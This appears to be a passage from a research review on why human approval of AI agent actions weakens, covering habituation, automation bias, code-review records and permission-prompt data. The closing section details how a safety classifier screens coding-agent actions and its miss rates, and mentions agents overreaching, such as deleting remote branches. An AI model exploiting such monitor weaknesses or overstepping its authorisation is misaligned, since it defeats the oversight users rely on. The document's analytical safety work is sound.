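There is good evidence that experts at work have the same problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 images in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were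 found by all six readers.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed real patients depended on them. Anthropic's experiment lacked both this sense of consequence and expert participants. Even with both, people in the radiology study missed more than twice as many targets when targets were rare.

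A 30% miss rate is still far below 86%, but miss rates get closer to that figure when targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items to find. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Anthropic's testers had no reason to expect even one dangerous command, so the target may have been rarer still for them.

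Researchers have had little success in reversing the effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection improved only when they inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between the long stretches of rare ones. This change also produced more false alarms. The evidence on slowing people down is mixed. Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion. Later work, such as the recent *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, has tried planted "probe" targets.

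Lapses of attention, as well as a shift in criterion, may cause people to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and recorded how often their minds wandered. They attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious will help less than giving them fewer requests to review.

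### Warnings that people have seen before

Rarity explains why people would expect a prompt to be harmless, but experiments on computer security warnings better explain why they might not read it at all. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, reports one experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to about 2 within three exposures. It also describes brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped markedly the second time a person saw a warning. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes this weaker response, which is called habituation and appears in the brain as well as in behaviour. The paper comes from the group behind much of this scanning work, which also includes Bonnie Anderson and Anthony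 Vance.

Most warnings in laboratory experiments repeat the same message, so two seconds can be enough for someone who has already read it twice. Permission prompts repeat the frame and the buttons, but the command inside is new each time. A person who skips the text on the fiftieth prompt therefore misses a command that did not appear in the first forty-nine.

*When information security depends on font size* notes that people who are habituated to notifications they see often may also tune out a new warning that looks similar. This could account for some of the misses at the start of Anthropic's sessions, since the testers had probably already spent years clicking "allow" in similar boxes.

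Changing a warning's appearance reduces habituation to some extent. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to warnings fell during each day and partly recovered overnight, but it fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The group then ran a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings shown when people install phone apps. People heeded the warnings less over time, but those who saw changing designs heeded them for longer and still did so at a high rate when the experiment ended. The benefit therefore lasts at least three weeks. A developer who approves an assistant's commands all year would see every variation many times, and the experiment doesn't show whether any benefit would remain by then.

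*The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports a newer pair of experiments on mobile payments, which compared people who saw an anti-fraud warning with people who did not, and then varied the warning's colour and wording. People who saw a warning took longer to respond, and the delay was greatest for medium-risk payments. This is some evidence that a good warning still interrupts a habit. But a longer pause measures effort, and it doesn't help catch fraud if people still approve the same payments.

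### Following a machine that is usually right

Unlike a mammogram, a permission prompt comes with implied advice, because an assistant that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied people working with machines that give advice, and called the resulting errors *automation bias*. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, from commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

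*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events and also gave six wrong instructions.

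Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had been watching the gauges all along. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although a glance at the right gauge would have shown that each was wrong.

The students failed to check even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. This fits badly with the idea that people check less because they have carefully estimated how reliable the machine is. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

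The aid did raise the overall rate of correct responses, from about 84 in 100 to about 89. An organisation that tracked only the total would consider the aid a success and miss the new kind of error.

A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, with 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Skitka varied whether a co-pilot was there to help monitor, whether the training said that students *could* or *must* verify the aid's instructions, and whether the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction. None of these made a significant difference to either type of error. Only a third kind of training, which taught students about automation bias, helped. It cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. Because the participants were spread over twelve combinations of conditions, the experiment could have missed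 modest effects, but it would probably have detected a large benefit from a second person or a reminder.

This is discouraging for approval gates, because adding a second approver and printing "please review carefully" on the form are the two easiest remedies. The co-pilots were also working on arithmetic problems at the same time, but second approvers usually have other work too.

Expertise only partly protects people from following an automated system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from about 82% to about 45% among the most experienced.

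### Making people answer for accuracy

If people check less because they feel that the machine is responsible, making them accountable should help. An early study, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later compared several kinds of accountability. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect.

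*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently from the students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of them that they would have to account for what they did had no significant effect, perhaps because most pilots already feel answerable for a flight. Afterwards the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable had performed better, whichever group they were in. This does not show that feeling accountable causes careful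 checking, since conscientious pilots are likely to do both.

These experiments were also short. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that nobody knew how long the effect of accountability lasts, and that in earlier studies the researcher was in the room and acted as an authority figure. Wilkins removed the authority figure and had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner. Those who expected an interview afterwards shared resources and scored differently from those who thought no one was collecting data. The game did not involve catching errors, so it shows only that accountability can change behaviour when no authority figure is present.

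Most approval gates record who approved what, but a reviewer may hear about slow approvals every week and about a wrong one only after a disaster. The evidence from the students suggests that this kind of accountability would reward speed and do little to help reviewers catch bad requests.

### Ownership, expertise and deadlines

Laboratory tasks isolate attention by design, so they leave out much of what surrounds an approval at work. In Anthropic's experiment, the largest omission is ownership. Developers care what happens to their own projects, and they know things a hired tester can't, such as which folder holds the only copy of the data. The accountability results suggest that ownership would raise the catch rate. So does *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which found that motivated people miss fewer rare targets. I expect developers to do better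 than 13.6% with blatantly dangerous commands in their own code. The improvement may be limited, though, since radiologists in the mammography study missed 30% of the cancers despite having strong reasons to care.

Expertise seems to matter less than one might hope. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far rarity shifted the criterion. The professionals were radiologists and baggage screeners, who look for the same few kinds of object every day. Expertise should matter more for someone who approves commands, because they have to work out what each one would do.

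Deadlines, however, may make people check less carefully, and none of these experiments gave participants a release deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that they adjust how closely they oversee an AI agent according to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and the time they have. It also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. Adjusting oversight for risk and trust is what calibrated trust would look like, but an experiment with one planted command per person can hardly detect it.

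It can, however, test the prediction that reviewers with calibrated trust still catch obviously dangerous requests. Anthropic's testers mostly did not catch them, and they caught fewer the longer they had been clicking, which looks more like habituation than calibrated trust. But they may instead have trusted, correctly, that the test environment was harmless. Distinguishing these explanations would require a version of the hospital study in which single dangerous-looking commands appeared over several months in the projects of developers who had agreed to take part and believed each command was real.

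## Records of code review and software release

Records of real work cover months or years, so they can show changes in how people review that a single experimental session would miss. Software development is well suited to this kind of study because its tools log every request, comment and approval.

### Approval boards that rarely refuse

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main regulator of British banks, studied why changes to computer systems so often caused outages at financial firms. Its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), draws on more than a million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019. Twenty-three banks, insurers and other firms each supplied 18 measures, and four more supplied their full logs of changes and incidents.

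Firms call a change "major" if they consider it high-risk or high-impact, and it usually needs approval from management and a change advisory board. Nearly 68,000 major changes caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%. The rate for all changes was 1.6%, which implies about 1.4% for those that were not major. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards were doing "flight control" rather than checking quality.

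The changes that got the most oversight failed most often, but this doesn't prove that the oversight was useless. Firms send changes to a board because they expect those changes to be harder. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and on the difficulty of splitting a major change into smaller ones. A fair test would compare similar major changes with and without board review, but the FCA had no such comparison.

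The approval rate doesn't show what share of bad changes a review board catches either. A board could reject 100 of 1,000 major changes and approve the other 900, of which 34 (3.8%) cause incidents. It would have caught about 75% of the bad changes if all 100 rejected changes would have caused incidents, but only about 10% if it had picked the 100 at random.

A board that rejects nothing may still prevent incidents. A team that expects hard questions may withdraw a weak proposal or fix it before the meeting. The board may also approve a change on condition that the team writes a plan for undoing it or moves the change to a quiet weekend. The FCA's definition of a board's job includes scheduling, and keeping two risky changes apart is useful even if nobody judges the quality of either. The FCA reports rejections but not withdrawals or amendments, so the size of these effects is unknown.

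The workload is a better reason for doubt. The average firm made nearly 3,000 major changes in the year, or about 57 a week. A board that spent ten minutes on each would meet for more than nine hours every week. The average firm also had about 113 incidents from major changes, so a board with that workload and no rejections would have approved roughly a hundred changes that went wrong. The board might not have been able to foresee most of these failures, but experts who examined each change properly would probably have refused a few.

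Firms shorten the approval process for emergency changes, yet only 1.5% of these changes caused a new incident. This could suggest that less checking does no harm, but the FCA offers two other explanations: an incident was often already open for the same problem, so staff may not have recorded a second one, and people may take more care in an emergency. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. A team could use the emergency route to avoid a slow approval board, although the FCA linked the use of emergency changes to old technology and did not report evidence of deliberate avoidance.

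All of this evidence comes from a single year, so it can't show that approval weakened over time. The boards may have approved nearly everything since they were set up.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents how code review changed at a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

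The order had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools and then kept rising with use, and the company came close to its target only in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Reviewers' workload therefore grew over many months, and there was no single date on which anyone had to decide how to handle it.

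The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

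Reviewers did not do less careful work in total. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month both before and after, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests grew so much that 21% of the new total is about 1.7 times as many as 39% of the old total, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Each reviewer seems to have had a roughly fixed amount of time for detailed reviews, and the extra changes were approved without comment or got no human review. This pattern fits overload better than habituation, which should also have reduced the number of comments each person wrote.

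An approval without a comment may still follow a careful review. Half of all pull requests were already approved without a comment before the surge, and by the end an AI reviewer had often raised the points a person might have made. But reviewers had no less to check, as the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

The delays show that the company kept up by giving fewer changes a written human comment. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests went from first commit to merging. It rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, much as queueing theory would predict, and then fell in early 2026. Reviewers had not caught up, although a manager looking at that figure would have concluded that they had. For pull requests that got a written human comment, the same measure peaked at about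 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because these pull requests fell from a peak of about 48% of all merged pull requests before the order to about 21%.

Part of this was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The growth in silent approvals came instead from hundreds of reviewers each deciding how long to spend on the next change.

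Reviewers did not review AI-written changes less carefully. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, got about 9% more human comments after the order, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure, but the results are at least evidence against the idea that people simply approved AI code without scrutiny.

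### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, even though human review coverage fell by a fifth and the number of written reviews fell by almost half. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had been the only thing stopping a large number of obvious faults, engineers would have had to undo more changes, and the share of reverts should have risen.

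It is much weaker evidence that the lost reviews had been worthless. The AI reviewers may have caught the same faults, the changes may have contained fewer faults, or the human reviewers may mostly have caught problems that nobody would revert a change for, such as confusing names or missing tests. These explanations have different implications. If the AI reviewers caught the same faults, for example, the company depends on them, and switching them off would be dangerous.

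A revert also happens only if someone notices the fault and chooses to undo the change. When fewer people read the code, faults may take longer to notice, and an engineer with AI tools may find it quicker to write a repair than to revert the change. He and colleagues looked for such repairs. In the seven days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors were mostly busier. The test is rough because the researchers could not tell which files each fix touched, so they could not link a fix to the change that required it.

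Even a constant revert rate can mean more total harm. If a team merges three times as many pull requests at the same revert rate, it will have three times as many reverts each month, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the rate. Other problems, such as security holes or code that nobody on the team understands, may take years to appear and may never lead to a revert.

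There was also no comparison company. The order, the AI tools and the AI reviewers all arrived within about a year, and the firm had an unlimited budget for AI tools, which few others have. Human review clearly shrank, and the timing makes overload the most likely reason. It is still not known whether the reduction in review harmed the product.

### Rising approval of AI-written code

The company's records show how reviewing changed overall, but not whether individual reviewers changed their judgement of similar work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this among people who review changes written by AI agents on GitHub. They used AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests (*AIDev*, 2026). From projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks), they selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. These people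 wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten groups, from least to most experienced. The approval rate was 27.9% in the first group and 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. The change was smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, with approval rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

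Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. Instead, comments fell as approvals rose, and reviewers with larger increases in approval rate tended to have larger drops in comments (a correlation of −0.56).

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as on the reviewer's effort. If the agents made fewer mistakes, a careful reviewer would approve more and comment less, and the reviewers who saw the most improvement would show the largest changes in both approvals and comments.

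Another problem is that the study measures approvals as a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, request changes or just comment. A pull request that gets three comment-only reviews before being approved therefore has an approval rate of 25%, while one that gets a single comment-only review first has a rate of 50%. Comment-only reviews fell from about 61% of all reviews in the first group to 52% in the last, so part of the rise in the approval rate may have occurred because changes needed fewer rounds of review, not because more of them were approved.

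*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) tracked how often projects accepted pull requests from five agents, using a sample of 7,156. Devin's acceptance rate rose steadily, while the other agents' rates were stable. Yet Yu and colleagues found the clearest rise in approvals for Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. Their sample differs in that it contains only frequent reviewers, but if those reviewers had become much more willing to approve Copilot's work, its acceptance rate would probably have risen too. Fewer rounds of review would explain both results, although either better agents or less demanding reviewers could have reduced the number of rounds.

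### Habituation or better agents

Yu and colleagues tried several ways to tell whether the reviewers or the code had changed. In one, they collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written changes 37.8% of the time and agent-written ones 30.7% of the time. By June the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agent-written ones reached 41.7% in July. This rules out reviewers becoming more lenient about everything, but it does not favour habituation over better agents, because either would produce the same pattern.

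The fall for human-written changes is also hard to explain. People may have given the easy tasks to agents and kept the hard ones, which would push the two rates in opposite directions even if reviewers kept the same standards. Yu and colleagues checked that agent-written changes had not become smaller, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found that acceptance rates differed by 29 percentage points between types of task, so even a moderate shift towards easier types could noticeably affect the rates.

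The best evidence for habituation comes from comparing how approval changes with a reviewer's experience and with the date. A new version of an agent reaches everyone at about the same time, so if better agents were causing the rise in approval, it should depend on the date. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers and found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and the typical reviewer in the study had written only 17 reviews, which is very few for separating the two effects.

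Experience could also improve the code itself. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the same dataset and found that people reviewing agent-written changes were often steering the agent rather than judging finished work. Someone who has done this thirty times probably gives clearer instructions and gets better code from the same agent. At their own company, He and colleagues similarly found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, while new model releases did not clearly increase AI users' advantage over non-users. An effect of experience could therefore mean that reviewers had become more skilled rather than that they had stopped checking the code.

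The median time between the opening of a pull request and a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because requests waited longer, not because people spent longer reading them. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of a growing workload. If so, overload may explain some of the fall in comments.

Whether approving more was a mistake depends on what happened to the approved code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human-written ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, with no clear difference for the other three agents. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human ones, but reverted those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human ones. On this evidence, reviewers who came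 to approve agents' work about as readily as people's were not obviously wrong, though they had reason to be warier of some agents than of others.

If trust is calibrated, it should rise most for the agents with the best records. In Yu and colleagues' data, approval rose by 1.8 points for Codex and 3.8 for Devin, even though Codex had the better record. But the margins of error (about −6 to +10 for Codex and −1 to +8 for Devin) are too wide to conclude much from this. The revert figures are also averages, so they can't show whether the agents improved during the seven months of the study. Many problems also never lead to a revert. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-checking program on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and concluded that getting merged is not a reliable sign of good code.

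A September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakened the case for habituation. It analysed the wording of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. Yu, Liu and Zhang expected inattentive reviewers to write vaguer, more repetitive comments, but they found no steady decline in vocabulary variety, amount of information, references to specific code or requests for action. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first group and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were as specific as before. This fits careful reviewers finding fewer faults at least as well as it fits careless reviewing.

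The follow-up used a language model that places sentences with similar meanings close together, and it did find that each reviewer's comments drifted away from their earlier ones. But different people's comments drifted in different directions, as they would if people had moved on to other kinds of work. A program trained on this drift to tell late comments from early ones scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, while always guessing "late" scored 0.71. Approval also tended to change before the wording did, so watching the wording would not give a manager early warning.

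Both papers acknowledge that the agents may have improved. These reviewers clearly approved more and commented less as they gained experience, but the reason is not well established, and the records support habituation less strongly than the first paper's title suggests. The most useful missing evidence is the number of defects later found in the changes each person approved early in the period, compared with those approved late.

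These 400 people also reviewed only a small part of what the agents wrote. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent-written pull requests have no record of a human review, and Duma and colleagues found that AI agents did much of the reviewing. Some of the unreviewed changes were probably never merged. Even so, the lack of human review probably weakened oversight more than a shift of a few points in how readily people approved the changes they did review.

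### More code, but not more comments

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured review over a longer period, in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They collected the figures to support a proposal for testing whether developers understand their own projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they found no traces of coding agents, with October 2025 to June 2026.

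The researchers counted a pull request as AI-written if it carried a visible trace, such as an agent's name in the commit record. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The true share is higher, because many tools leave none. The researchers also separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these accounts "fleet operators", whether or not they use AI. The quarterly figures below combine the researchers' monthly figures.

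| | Jan–Mar 2024 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Merged changes with a human review** | | | |
| No AI detected | 77% | 81% | 78% |
| AI detected | – | 73% | 70% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 40% | 22% |
| **Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed** | | | |
| No AI detected | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| AI detected | – | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| High-volume accounts | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

People still reviewed most ordinary changes, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line as before. Much of that fall came from changes getting larger. Reviewed changes with no detected AI grew by over 60%, from an average of about 370 lines to about 600, while the average number of comments per change fell by roughly a fifth, from about 1.4 to 1.1. AI-written changes averaged about 760 lines and received about 1.2 comments each.

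Whether this means less scrutiny depends on what the extra lines contain. Bodkin and colleagues counted up to 20,000 lines per change and included program-generated files, which reviewers can often skip. If the extra lines are ordinary code, people in these projects acted much like the reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied, writing about as many comments as before on far more code.

The timing also suggests that coding agents did not cause the whole fall in comments per line. More than half of it had happened by the last quarter of 2025, when only about 3% of pull requests had a trace of AI. Undetected AI use may account for some of this early fall, since developers could already copy code from a chatbot without leaving a trace. Comments on changes with no detected AI fell almost as far in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, from 4.0 per 1,000 lines to about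 2.2, so new projects joining the sample are not the main reason.

Across all three groups combined, coverage, the share of merged changes with a human review, fell from 76% to 69%. This was mostly because high-volume accounts grew from 5% of merged changes to 15%, and people reviewed few of those accounts' changes. The drop could have happened even if reviewers of ordinary changes were as careful as before. But in the 332 repositories that were active throughout, coverage was about 78% in the second quarter of 2026, slightly higher than in early 2024. The decline was concentrated in newer or less active projects.

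The established projects therefore kept up their human reviews during a surge in AI-written code, while the company under orders to double its output did not. One possible reason is that open-source projects have no target to meet and can leave pull requests waiting or reject them. Across all the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, about 75% of the pull requests submitted in early 2024 were merged within eight weeks, compared with 57% of those submitted in the second quarter of 2026. The mix of projects and contributors also changed, so the drop does not prove that maintainers became more selective. At He and colleagues' company, which measured success by the number of merged pull requests, the share that people merged fell only from 91% to 85%.

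## Records of how people approve the actions of AI coding agents

People review code after an AI agent has written it, but they answer permission prompts while the agent is still working, and much more often. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read project files without permission but needs it for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Nearly all the published figures on how people answer come from companies that sell the agents and have an interest in showing that their newer controls work.

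### Ways to avoid the prompt

A developer who is tired of prompts can write an allow rule, a line in a settings file that approves a type of command in advance. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule for every command that starts with "python" is much broader, because the agent can write and run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt gives a similar standing approval. Bypass mode turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks.

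A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so it protects the user even if nobody reads the command. Anthropic's sandbox lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. It cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Sandboxes take effort to maintain, though, because tasks that need the network or other files require exceptions.

Allow rules and bypass mode reduce coverage. The approval rate doesn't show this, because it counts only the prompts that still appear.

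### How Claude Code users stopped answering prompts

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the prompts add up, appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

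Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests growing trust, but acknowledges that everyone started in manual mode, so some people may have been changing a default they never wanted. The data also compare different people. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Users that heavy may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

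In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, since Anthropic released newer models in between. Allow rules could have lowered the rate. If people mostly write rules for commands they always approve, the remaining prompts should be for more doubtful commands.

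Settings files are better evidence that manual approval is weakening, because they show what people have stopped checking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Almost all of these rules were broad. 5% of active users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed everything that starts with an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

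About half of the command-line users had therefore given up most of the manual approval step before Anthropic replaced it. Not all of them took a large risk by doing so. Someone who runs the agent in a disposable container with no passwords or valuable files has little need for prompts, and Anthropic provides a ready-made container for this purpose. The figures don't separate these users from people who turned off prompts on their main work computer.

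On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the classifier in place of prompts, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it began extending this to most of its other Claude apps. Its documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use its settings for US health-privacy law. People who still use manual mode can leave it by answering an approval prompt with "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

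### Similar changes at OpenAI, Microsoft and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes familiar ways of avoiding these requests. Some users switch to "Full Access" mode, which removes the sandbox's limits. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself without restrictions.

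In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent approves or refuses requests by its coding agent, Codex, to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent does not check its actions.

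Microsoft has kept manual approval as the default for GitHub's Copilot agent in its code editor, VS Code, but has made the alternatives easier to reach. In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a choice of permission levels, including Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions. In June, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) described Autopilot as "enabled by default", and Techzine reported that the release turned it on for all users. This apparently means only that everyone can now select it, because Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* still says that sessions start with manual permissions. Users can also choose "Assisted permissions", in which a language model reviews each action and leaves any it does not approve to the user. However, sessions that run in a separate working copy of the project always allow every action.

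*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says that users stop inspecting approvals carefully as the approvals accumulate, especially when running several agents at once, but it gives no measurement of this. Cursor's sandbox made agents stop 40% less often, and about a third of requests on supported systems now run in it. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* later added a classifier for actions that the user's allow list doesn't cover and that can't run in the sandbox.

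These companies compete and copy each other's features, so their decisions are not independent evidence that approval prompts fail. But OpenAI also found the same broad Python rules, which makes it less likely that Claude Code's users are unusual.

### How the classifier decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches rarely need approval, and most edits inside the project folder don't need it either, since the developer can review them afterwards. Narrow allow rules still apply, but Claude Code ignores broad ones. If a developer had allowed every Python command in manual mode, switching to auto mode means those commands are checked again.

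The classifier reviews the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. In the first, a model outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, a second stage reviews the same material using step-by-step reasoning before deciding.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent from arguing for a dangerous command and keeps out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A version that received only the actions missed fewer dangerous ones but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

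The classifier applies more than twenty blocking rules, which cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging and searching for passwords. It then checks for a few standard exceptions and for the user's consent, which has to cover the specific action. For example, a user at Anthropic asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the remote copy of the project. The classifier is meant to block this, because the user may have wanted to delete only the branches on their own computer.

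Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overreaching actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions. The 17% miss rate comes from a sample of only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

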